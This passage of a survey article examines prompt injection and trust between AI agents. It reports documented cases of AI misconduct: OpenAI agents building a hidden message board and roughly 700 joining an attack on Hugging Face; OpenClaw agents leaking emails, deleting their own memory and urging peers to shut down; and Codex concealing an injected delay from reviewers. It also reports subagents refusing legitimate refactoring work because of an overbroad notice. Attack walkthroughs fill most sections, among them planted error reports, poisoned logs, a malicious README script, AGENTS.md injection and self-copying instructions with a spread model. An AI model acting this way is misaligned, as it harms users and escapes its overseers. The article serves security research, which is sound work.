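| Model, personal assistant | Hostile agent | Text in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 48.3% | 20.6% |
| Llama 70B | 70.1% | 46.0% |
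| Mistral Nemo | 53.7% | 79.4% |
| Command-R | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 | 20.4% | 73.5% |

One possible reason is that the planner assigns work by writing a specialist's name in a fixed form, and the injected text contains an instruction to repeat a line in that form. A successful attack would then look like a normal assignment. But the software company uses the same form, and injected text in its tool output succeeded only 3.8% of the time on Qwen3, so the form alone can't explain the difference. Whether hostile agents or hostile tools are more dangerous seems to depend heavily on the team.

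Larger models did worse against hostile agents. The attack success rate was 67.6% for the smaller Llama model and 81.7% for the larger one, and it was higher for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers relate this to earlier work that found more capable models less secure. But the traitor used the same model as its victims, so larger victims also faced a more capable attacker. Qwen3's low overall rate could likewise mean that it resists manipulation well or that it is poor at manipulating other agents. Testing every attacker model against every victim model would separate these effects.

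The benchmark also starts after the attacker has compromised one agent, so its figures don't measure the chance that an outsider takes over a team. If a planted web page compromised an agent 10% of the time, and a compromised agent then succeeded 60% of the time, the whole attack would succeed 6% of the time. Even that might be too high, since an agent that has read an injected instruction may pursue it less persistently than one given the goal in its system prompt.

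As a defence, Nöther and colleagues added a guardian, an agent that reads the messages between the others and ends the session if it detects hostile behaviour. It reduced the attacks' success rate by 55% for Llama 70B, 63% for Mistral Nemo, 30% for Command-R and 27% for GPT-4.1. These are relative reductions, so a 27% cut in a rate of 75% would still leave about 55%. In sessions without an attack, a model judging the teams' plans gave them similar marks with and without the guardian. The guardian can detect suspicious arguments, but it would have more trouble with a message like the orchestrator's, which contained a short, ordinary-looking request.

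None of the models in these comparisons dates from 2026. Newer models resist planted text much better in some single-agent tests, but the Claude results above are a reason not to assume that this resistance holds when another agent relays the text. The harness also delivered the agents' messages, so no agent had to read them from a file printed by a terminal. Reading messages through a terminal could change the results in either direction. A peer's note would arrive as tool output, which should reduce its authority, but the agent would also lose any reliable label showing that the note came from a peer.

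### Instructions that copy themselves

A hostile instruction can also include an order to pass it on. In 2024 Stav Cohen and co-authors demonstrated this with AI email assistants in a laboratory setting. An instruction in an email got the receiving assistant to include that instruction in its own messages, so that the next assistant could read it too. The researchers called their program Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

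*Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, extended the idea to teams of agents later that year. In their experiments, the copied instruction could also direct agents to steal data, commit fraud or disrupt the system. Once infected, more capable models carried out these attacks more effectively. Lee and Tiwari also tested tagging, which marks text from other agents so that a model can tell it apart from a user's request, but tagging alone didn't give enough protection.

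The Italian researchers who compared the three routes point out that infections in that study depended partly on the agents' surroundings, not just on direct messages between them. This makes the effect of the messages harder to isolate, but it also makes the study more like cases where agents share files, since a note in a project folder is part of their surroundings. The models in both 2024 experiments are now old, so the results show that self-copying is possible but provide little evidence about current infection rates.

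### When an instruction spreads

Whether a self-copying instruction spreads depends on how many agents read each copy and how often a reader passes it on. Epidemiologists describe diseases in a similar way, with the number of people that one infected person goes on to infect:

R = n × p

Here n is the number of agents that read a message from an infected agent, and p is the chance that a reader both obeys the instruction and relays it. If five agents read each message and p is 30%, one infected agent infects 1.5 others on average. Those infect 2.25, and the fifth round adds about 7.6. If p is 10%, R is 0.5, and each round is on average half the size of the one before. The expected number of further infections, over all rounds, is then

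R/(1 − R) = 0.5/0.5 = 1

A value above 1 doesn't guarantee that the instruction will keep spreading. If each message has five readers and each reader has a 30% chance (p) of relaying the instruction, the chance that none of the first five relays it is 17% (0.7⁵). Including later rounds, the chance that the chain dies out is about 32%.

These figures are based on the assumptions that every infected agent sends one message to five agents that haven't yet seen the instruction, that each reader decides independently with the same p, and that the instruction doesn't change along the way. It is also assumed that there are always more agents to infect and that no person or filter steps in. Real teams break all of these assumptions, so the figures can be too high or too low.

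In a small team, the message soon returns to agents that have already read it, so its spread slows even if nobody notices the attack. An agent that summarizes the message may also drop the instruction to pass it on, which stops the spread, but the harmful request may survive in plainer and more persuasive words.

The independence assumption can make spread look less likely than it is. Agents in the same team often share a model, so an instruction that works on one is likely to work on the rest. Suppose one team in ten uses a model that always obeys and relays a certain instruction, while the other teams' models never do. The average p is 10%, which gives R = 0.5 for five readers and suggests the instruction will die out. Inside the vulnerable team, however, p is 100% and R is 5, so the instruction spreads there.

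Shared files raise n, the number of readers. A delivered message may have five readers, but a note in a project folder reaches every agent that opens the file until someone deletes the note. If 20 agents read it over a month, R exceeds 1 once p is above 5%. The general threshold is p = 1/n, so for a notice board with 50 readers, p must be below 2% to keep R below 1. Restricting who reads a file can therefore be as effective as making each reader more resistant.

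The compliance rates in this section can't simply replace p, because running a harmful command is different from passing it on. The corrupted-tool attack in BAD-ACTS comes closest, since one agent had to repeat an order and another had to carry it out. It succeeded between 14.0% and 59.4% of the time, depending on the model. If a self-copying instruction succeeded at those rates at every step, and each copy had five readers, R would be between 0.7 and 3.0, so the instruction could either die out or spread. The attack also never required the second agent to pass the order on.

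An instruction can spread without telling agents to copy it. Agents that keep shared notes pass on whatever seems useful to the project, which is why B copied the stranger's advice about compression. If A adds the same advice to another file because it sounds helpful, p goes up even though no one has attacked the team.

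## How deployed coding agents pass messages, and how researchers have hijacked them

The developers of a product's harness decide how messages pass between agents, as researchers did in the team experiments. The method they choose determines how much agent A can learn about who sent a request.

### Messages between Claude Code sessions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start subagents, which work in their own contexts and return their results to the agent that started them. It also has an experimental feature called agent teams, off by default, in which a lead agent starts several teammates. Each teammate is a full session and can message any other teammate by name.

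Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that every agent in a team has a mailbox, a file in the user's home folder. The harness writes each message to the recipient's mailbox and delivers it from there, so the recipient doesn't have to run a command to receive it. The harness also labels the message as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. A teammate can't approve a blocked action on the user's behalf, and an agent that was refused permission can't get around the refusal by passing the job to a teammate.

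If A and B were teammates, A would know that the request for the longer timeout came from B and not from the user, which is enough to judge it on its merits. But the label wouldn't show the source of any text that B had copied from elsewhere.

In auto mode, a classifier decides which actions Claude Code may take without asking the user. It also checks each message between agents before delivery and can block it. If a message contains a claim that the user has approved something, the classifier treats that claim as untrusted. Even a genuine approval of a plan doesn't always mean that anyone has read it. When a teammate has to submit a plan before editing anything, the harness approves the plan in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead's review. The teammate's edits still need the usual permissions.

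Sessions that a user started separately can message each other too. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the receiving model normally gets plain text with the sender's name and a reply address. Commands in the text don't run, and the harness instructs the model not to change its configuration at another session's request. The harness labels a subagent's message with the name of the subagent's session, so only the message text, which the subagent writes itself, identifies the subagent.

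Scripts can also post to a session's inbox, and the harness tries to verify that the session itself started the script. On Linux it can trace the script's process even after the process has ended, but on macOS only while the process is running. On Windows it relies on a secret token instead. If it can't verify the script, a session that skips permission prompts holds the message by default until the user approves it. The operating system provides this evidence, so nobody can fake it by typing a name, but it identifies only the program that posted the text.

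When a message reaches an idle session, it starts a new turn, as a user's prompt does. The model therefore probably reads it in the same part of the conversation as the user's words and has to use the added sender information to tell them apart. Role probes showed that such labels can affect a model less than the style of the text does, though nobody appears to have probed these messages.

Anthropic also limits loops by having the receiving harness restrict how fast each sender can send messages, drop identical repeats within a short period and queue at most 50 messages. These limits would slow down a self-copying instruction, but the check for repeats wouldn't catch a copy that each agent had reworded.

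### What Codex passes on and what it hides

Codex runs its subagents in separate threads. According to OpenAI's documentation, when many are running, it waits for all the results it requested and then returns one combined response. In a similar beta feature for developers, a root agent also combines its subagents' answers into the final one, according to OpenAI's guide. A sentence that one subagent took from a web page can therefore end up in the root agent's own answer.

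*Codex CLI Multi-Agent v2* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer method of passing messages that gives each one a type and a reply address. The older method added only a string of text to the recipient's queue.

In June 2026 OpenAI began encrypting the messages that start a subagent, continue a conversation with it or give it further work. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the local record now contains an encrypted version of the text, and the field that used to hold the readable text is empty. OpenAI's servers decrypt the text for the receiving model, so the developer can't read it (Vaughan, 2026, *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*).

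Encryption may protect the messages from other programs on the developer's machine, but it makes a hijacking harder to investigate. If a Codex agent reads a planted web page and then sends a subagent a strange order, the developer can't do the obvious check of comparing the order with the page, because they no longer have the order.

Codex keeps at least some of its harness's guidance apart from tool output. *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints (#19805)*, by jif-oai, describes giving root agents and subagents different instructions, each in its own developer message. A subagent can start with a copy of its parent's history, so without this change it might also have read guidance meant for the parent. An earlier change, *feat: sub-agent injection*, added notices to the parent when a subagent finishes and revised the model's prompt to keep those notices from confusing it.

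Some developers connect agents from different companies themselves. *Event-Driven Agent Communication for Codex*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes linking Codex and Claude Code through third-party messaging tools to hand over review findings and block unsafe commits. What the receiving agent learns about a sender then depends on a tool that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wrote.

### A safety notice that stopped legitimate work

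Claude Code has put some of its own notices inside tool results. *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code* (Pico, 2026) discusses a user's complaint about a reminder that Claude Code added whenever an agent read or searched files. The reminder was meant to stop Claude from improving malware, but it contained an unconditional instruction to refuse to improve the code. The user had started five Claude Opus 4.7 subagents to reorganize a legitimate open-source project, and three of them refused to write any code.

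Those three subagents obeyed a genuine notice too literally. An agent that gives no authority to anything in tool output could make the opposite mistake, since it has good reason to ignore a notice it finds there.

One complaint can't establish Pico's claim that better wording won't solve the problem, especially when the sentence lacked an obvious qualifier. But the notice's position does create a lasting difficulty. Anthropic's words and the file author's words arrive in the same tool result, so anyone who can edit the file can imitate the notice. A model that learns to distrust the imitation may come to distrust the original too. Sending such notices under their own role, as Codex does with its guidance for subagents, would make real notices easier to tell from imitations.

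### Planted error reports

Researchers have hijacked several of these products, mostly by planting text where an agent would read it during ordinary work. Such a demonstration shows that the planted text can lead to a harmful action, but not how often attackers use the method. It shows how often the attack works only if the researchers also count their failures.

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, attacked coding agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report.

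*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet formatted its report so that part of it looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. A developer then asked a coding agent to fix the open errors. The agent fetched the report through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, and used the developer's permissions to run the command in the false advice. Agents did this even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

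Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Instead, it added a filter for one string, which an attacker could avoid by changing the wording.

Sentry has a point, since its service depends on accepting reports from strangers' browsers. But it's in a better position than a harness that reads a terminal, because it knows which fields the sender of a report filled in and which advice it wrote itself. It could keep the two visibly separate when an agent requests them. The agent might still ignore the difference, but it would have the information needed to tell them apart.

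At the security conference DEF CON in August, Tenet presented related attacks on two other services. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one in which the attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and copies word for word into its log. When an analyst asks Claude Code to review the blocked request, the agent follows the instructions in it, redirects the company's web domain to the attacker and reports the problem as solved. Tenet also planted a false alert in Datadog, a monitoring service, and got Claude Code to run a command that stole passwords and keys for cloud services.

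All the figures for these attacks come from Tenet, which has an interest in making the danger look large:

| Tenet's figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Successful attacks on coding agents in its June tests | How well the attack works on each agent |
| More than 100 | Agents that acted on a planted error report | How many agents read one and did nothing |
| 2,388 | Organizations with a public key that accepts false reports | How many let an agent read Sentry and run commands |
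| 9 out of 10 | Successful attacks on Claude Code through Cloudflare's log | How well the attack works on other agents |
| More than 2,700 | Datadog keys that Tenet found in the open | How many lead to an agent that can run commands |

News reports differ on what the 85% rate covers. Muncaster applies it to the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Forkast applies it to Claude Code alone. The rate for Cloudflare is imprecise. If Tenet made ten attempts and nine succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

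The count of more than 100 agents is the most informative figure because it includes agents at real companies, one of them worth $250 billion. Some organizations had therefore connected an agent to Sentry in a way that made the attack possible, although the attacker in these cases was still Tenet. The figure of 2,388 organizations is much less useful for judging risk because it doesn't show how many had given an agent both Sentry access and a terminal. If one in ten had, about 240 would be exposed.

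Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* goes further and calls half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. It bases this on the 42% of Fortune 500 companies that use Cloudflare and the 48% that use Datadog, but a company can use either service without letting an agent act on its logs. Tenet reported its findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. Neither article on the August attacks includes a reply from any of the three companies.

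### A library that recommends its own checker

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, which opposes the rapid adoption of AI for cyber defence, hijacked Claude Code and Codex while the agents were checking someone else's code for security problems. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how the researchers copied a real open-source library and added a script that appeared to run well-known security tools but also started a hidden program of their own. They also added harmless source code that seemed to belong to the program, and a short passage in the library's README file recommending the script.

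They then asked each agent to test the library's security. Both agents ran on Linux in their standard configuration, with a classifier approving commands it classed as safe. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5. In each case the agent inspected the files, treated the script as a sensible part of the review and ran it, which started the attacker's program on the user's machine.

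The README's recommendation to run a checker before submitting changes would have been good advice in an honest project, and nothing in the file ordered an attack. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should give a README some trust, which makes sense when the user owns the project. Here the user wanted to know whether the library was safe, so the agent should have treated the README as part of what it was investigating. How much an agent should trust the same sentence depends on why it is reading it, so a label with the file's name isn't enough to decide.

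More capable models sometimes noticed that something was wrong but ran the program anyway. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match its supposed source code. The researchers had written the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't need to change it for the other models.

AI Now repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. Its brief also mentions that the maintainer of another open-source project hid a blunt instruction to delete code. Claude Code detected and stopped that attack, but some other agents didn't. An agent's resistance to blunt orders is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a plausible recommendation.

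The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. The brief doesn't report a reply. AI Now concludes that no agent able to run arbitrary code should read untrusted data. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that training can't remove the weakness but rejects the idea that it makes AI useless for defence. He blames the common practice of giving one agent untrusted data, a terminal and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection. His conclusion fits the evidence better, because the experiment tested that combination and doesn't show what would happen if one agent read the library and a separate, isolated machine ran its scripts.

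### An instruction file written by a dependency

Coding agents give AGENTS files more weight than ordinary files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how other software can write one. NVIDIA's security testers built a small program that used a library they had made malicious. When the library ran, it checked for a setting that indicates it is running in Codex's environment and, if it found the setting, wrote an AGENTS file into the project.

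The user had asked Codex to change a greeting. The new file contained instructions to insert a five-minute delay into the program and leave it out of every summary. Codex inserted the delay. In a code comment, it also asked whichever AI system would summarize the change for human reviewers not to mention the delay. The comment is a message from one agent to another through a shared file. The second agent would find it in code written by Codex, with nothing to show that the instructions came from the library.

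OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds little to the existing danger of a compromised dependency. That is largely right, since the library could already run code before Codex read anything and could have caused the same delay itself.

Still, hijacking Codex gives the attacker a way to change the project itself. Codex was working in an isolated environment, and its changes were meant to leave that environment as a proposal for the project. By using the library to direct Codex, the attacker could get a change into the project under the agent's name, where a reviewer would expect the agent's work. The change would remain even if the library were later removed. NVIDIA recommends pinning dependency versions, watching instruction files for unexpected edits, and using two of its own security tools.

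### What the vendors repaired

Vendors' fixes have mostly limited what a hijacked agent can reach. Microsoft found that Claude Code, when it ran automatically on GitHub, applied stricter limits to its shell than to its file-reading tool, so text planted in a GitHub discussion could lead the agent to read secret keys from its own process. In version 2.1.128, Anthropic blocked access to the files that exposed the keys, but the agent still reads strangers' comments.

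The security researcher Aonan Guan hijacked GitHub-based agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through titles and comments posted on the site. According to daily.dev, Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None of the companies published an advisory about the repairs, so people running older versions were not warned of the danger.

The classifiers that approve commands can also fail. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that one attack gets past auto mode 80% of the time by hiding harmful code in a file that an innocent-looking program loads.

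### Attacks that cross from one agent to another

Tenet's August work on Sentry included an attack through Seer, Sentry's own AI agent for investigating errors. Seer read a false report and adopted the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent that trusted Seer then received the fix and ran the attacker's code. In the June attack, the coding agent read a stranger's text that looked like Sentry's advice. This time the advice did come from Sentry's agent, so a check of the sender would have passed. Tenet's success rate of nine out of ten is for the Cloudflare attack, not this one.

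AppOmni, which sells security for business software, had shown a similar weakness in November 2025 in ServiceNow, which companies use to handle support requests. ServiceNow's AI agents could by default find each other and hand over work. A user with few permissions planted an instruction in a record. When an employee with more permissions had an agent process that record, the agent got a more powerful agent to read or change data that the attacker couldn't access. The agents acted with the employee's permissions, which makes this another confused deputy. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation. Customers can reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve powerful actions and by separating agents into teams.

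Agents from different companies can communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025. Later that year Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a financial assistant that used this protocol to consult a malicious research agent. The research agent added its own requests during the conversation, without having to plant anything in a document. It got the assistant to reveal its instructions and, in another test, to buy shares that the user hadn't asked for. The user saw only the final answer. Unit 42 built both agents, so the test shows what the protocol permits rather than a flaw in an existing product. A digital signature could confirm which agent sent a message, but it wouldn't have prevented this attack because the malicious agent was using its own identity.

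Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. In September 2025, Rehberger described how one coding agent can rewrite another's settings when both work on the same computer. Planted text hijacks GitHub Copilot, which then edits the configuration or instruction files that Claude Code reads. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads the changed files and can run the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's restrictions. In August, Microsoft had fixed a related flaw that let Copilot turn off its own requests for approval. Such a fix protects an agent from its own edits, but the files of every other agent on the machine also need protection.

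Anthropic's rule that a session shouldn't change its configuration at another session's request doesn't cover this case, because Claude Code receives no request. It finds a settings file in the usual place, and the file doesn't show whether the developer or Copilot edited it last.

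## Observed cases of agents reading each other's messages

Demonstrations of prompt injection on a product usually end once the planted text has worked. Two reports from 2026 follow groups of agents for longer, as messages from people and other agents keep arriving. In one, researchers were trying to break the agents. In the other, OpenAI's agents found a way to write to each other, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

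### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on two weeks in which twenty AI researchers talked to six agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software that the LivePI tests attacked. Each had its own virtual machine, an unrestricted shell, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Every agent had an owner who had set it up and could change its permissions.

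An agent's memory and instructions were text files. OpenClaw put the instruction files into the context on every turn, and the agent could edit any of them. If someone persuaded an agent to save a sentence in one of those files, the sentence would appear in later turns as part of the agent's own instructions, with nothing to show who had suggested it.

Most of the agents' actions began with a message from a person. OpenClaw could also wake an agent on a schedule, but that feature often failed during the study, and the agents rarely used it to pursue anything on their own. The study is therefore mostly about how agents respond to messages.

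### Requests from people other than the owner

The agents carried out most requests from non-owners, including some from people the owner had never mentioned, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Doug and Mira ran commands, listed files and moved data for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another researcher told Ash time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, and later the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but sent the whole email with the number included when a researcher asked for it.

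In these cases the agents seem to have judged a request by how harmful it looked, not by whether the sender had the right to make it. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. OpenClaw may have contributed by giving everyone's group-chat messages the same role as the owner's, as it did in the LivePI tests.

### Impersonating the owner

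One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the user ID, which Discord keeps constant, was not the owner's, and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted the researcher as Chris. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Earlier attempts by several researchers to impersonate the owner had failed.

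Unlike a note in a terminal, a user ID offers evidence of who sent a message, because the sender can't change it by typing. Ash used the ID in the first channel but relied on the sender's name and the tone of the messages in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions so the agent can check against it in every channel. That would help only if a stranger couldn't talk the agent into editing those instructions.

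A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him. But they confirmed their view by asking Andy's Discord account, which the researcher had said was stolen, and an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as support, although both relied on that one account. If the email had been true, the real Andy would have had no way to convince them.

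### A rulebook that changed after the agent trusted it

In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it.

The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On one, a security test day, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and pointed it to the constitution, Ash emailed Flux and tried to persuade it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed people from the server.

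Checking the document when Ash saved the link would not have caught the researcher's instructions, because the researcher hadn't written them yet. Ash continued to trust the document after its contents changed. The stranger's sentence in the notes shared by agents A and B stayed the same once B had copied it, but Ash had saved only a link, so the text could change after everyone had accepted it. A provenance record would have to cover each revision of the document to catch this.

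Ash also shared the link with other agents and explained the constitution's purpose, though neither the researcher nor the document had told it to. The recommendation came from a fellow agent, but a stranger controlled the document's text.

### Teaching, warning and misreading

Agents can also pass on useful skills. Doug had learned to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. When Mira ran the first command Doug suggested, it produced a suspiciously small file. Mira opened the file and found a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated visitors, instead of the paper. The two agents compared their machines, and Doug suggested another address, which worked. Mira could try each suggestion and look at the result, so it didn't have to decide how far to trust Doug.

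A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and only Mira complied. After Andy reminded both agents to deal with their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Although nobody had told the agents to discuss her, Doug then warned Mira that the researcher was using the same sequence of requests on both of them. Mira reviewed its own exchanges with her, agreed, asked Andy for guidance and decided to refuse such requests in future.

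Doug's warning was reasonable, but a deceived agent could have sent the same kind of message. After the two weeks, the researcher who had made the file requests tried to get Ash to send one. She posed as Ash's owner, described an invented emergency involving a named person, and asked Ash to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several participants had asked her about the message. They could see that Ash had sent the warning, but not who had given it to Ash.

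An agent can be wrong about which messages are its own. When Ash and Flux compared notes on Discord, Flux saw its own earlier messages, correctly labeled with its user ID, and concluded that a second copy of itself was posting. It began publishing its source code to compare with the supposed copy's, and the exchange went on for about six minutes before Flux sorted out the confusion. Ash described the mistake correctly but didn't step in.

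In another test, a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. They kept replying for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Each message was enough to prompt a reply, even though the conversation no longer served either owner.

### Attempts that failed

The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused to publish a fake system notice addressed to other agents after decoding the hidden part and finding an instruction to send private identifiers to an outside email address. It also rejected instructions in an image, false configuration commands and more than 14 variants of a forged administrator's tag. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even after several assurances that it was only an exercise. Jarvis had handed over private emails but refused to alter them on the disk it shared with the mail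 server.

The messages that worked looked like ordinary requests, house rules or an owner asking for help, while many that failed looked like attacks. This fits the experiments with planted text, in which plausible recommendations sometimes worked better than blunt orders. But the study didn't measure the difference. The researchers varied the agent, the sender and the wording from case to case, and they didn't document every failed attempt. Ash was involved in most of the serious failures, which could reflect its model, its settings or how often people targeted it.

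Shapira and colleagues correctly argue that one concrete counterexample is enough to establish a vulnerability. They weren't trying to estimate failure rates, and their eleven chosen examples can't show what an agent typically does.

### Moltbook

Some of the agents' messages left the laboratory through Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Shapira and colleagues, 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. That figure counts accounts and doesn't show how many agents read or acted on a given post, or how many posts a person had requested.

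A post by Ash shows why these differences matter. A researcher had sent Ash a fictional password and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so with her approval it wiped its entire local email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. The next day, Ash's owner asked for a summary and a post about the previous day, and Ash announced on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work". A day later, people outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting a password without authorization.

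The accusation was wrong because the email still existed and the password's owner had approved the deletion. The other agent probably relied on Ash's post or someone's version of it, but the only evidence for that is the timing. This one exchange shows that a false report can spread from agent to agent, but not how often that happens. To measure that, researchers would have to post the same claim from different accounts, record which agents read it, and compare their later actions with those of agents that hadn't seen it.

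### A message board on a package server

The second report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers far more agents and has a much fuller record. In an incident at OpenAI in July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

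About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for other ways to succeed. They noticed that they all installed software from the same package server.

An agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could create a folder in the server's cache, and other agents could see the folder's name. On 8 July, one agent used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages the same way.

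Agents read the board by listing its folders with their own commands, so the messages arrived as tool output, like the notes that agent A printed. They began each folder name with "zz" because their listing tool sorted in reverse alphabetical order and would show those names first. The list soon grew too long to read comfortably, so one agent created a folder as its mailbox and asked others to leave replies inside. A later agent inspected a mailbox and copied the idea, and by 13 July the agents had sent 19,504 messages using mailboxes. A mailbox showed who a message was for but didn't prove who had left it.

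No outsider planted these messages. The agents largely cooperated although they had no authority over each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The case is therefore better evidence about missing provenance and persuasion by peers than about prompt injection by an attacker.

### Names that anyone could type

Each agent made up a name, often from its task number, and typed it into its messages. METR was at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. With a fuller set of records, it could trace nearly every message to its writer, and it concluded that names were usually reliable, apart from some cases of mistaken identity. Agents reading the board couldn't check names this way because they had only the messages.

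The agent that started the board saw others posting and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realizing that the others had followed its example. Another agent lost part of its history when its container restarted, then found messages on the board that it had no record of sending. Unlike Flux, it recognized them as its own.

The agents often understood very short, cryptic messages immediately. METR suggests that they could work out what was left out because they ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks. Models seem to rely on writing style when judging who is speaking, but these similarities would have made style a poor clue to the sender.

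### What the agents believed

Agents tested some claims before relying on them. When one posted a way to calculate the answer to any task, another obtained an answer independently and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. An early theory was that a lack of memory caused unexplained restarts, but it lost support when agents reported restarts without a memory shortage.

Other claims did harm before anyone could test them. One agent predicted a wave of restarts from very little evidence and convinced others to bring their plans forward, but the wave didn't come when predicted. There was no sign of deceit. If the others had been able to reliably identify the sender, they would have known who was to blame, but the forecast would have been no more accurate.

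The most important belief the agents shared, that a grader would read the records of their work, was also false, as OpenAI ran no such grader. Agents had inferred this from a paper about the benchmark and passed it on to newcomers as fact. An agent that traced the belief to its source would have found a real paper, but the mistake was assuming that OpenAI had followed it.

Agents also gave each other work. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it, though it had no authority over them. METR notes that agents may have treated such requests as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR didn't investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

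METR also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
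| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Orders from peers appear in only a quarter of the cases. The board seems to have influenced agents more through information about an opportunity than through instructions. A defence that only looks for instructions would miss this kind of influence, since a report of a working method can redirect an agent just as well. But METR had no time to check these classifications in detail, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

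Some agents treated their peers' conduct as a reason to take part in the attack. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

Peers could also dissuade an agent from acting. One agent asked the board whether it might email the owner of a dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. This check was less dependable when nobody replied. An agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took the lack of replies as permission.

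In the clearest case of persuasion, an agent had promised to run an experiment likely to ruin its own task. It tried to postpone, but a peer urged it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others. The agent decided to go ahead, citing fairness and the value to the group. METR couldn't confirm that the agent ran the experiment.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of peer pressure, because the agents had similar models and goals, and many might have attacked Hugging Face on their own if they had found the same opening. To separate the effect of peer pressure from that of knowing about the opening, researchers would have to give some agents the technical information without any sign that others were using it. The 90% figure also can't be generalized to all agents, because it covers only those that had found the board and kept using it, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI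 had launched.

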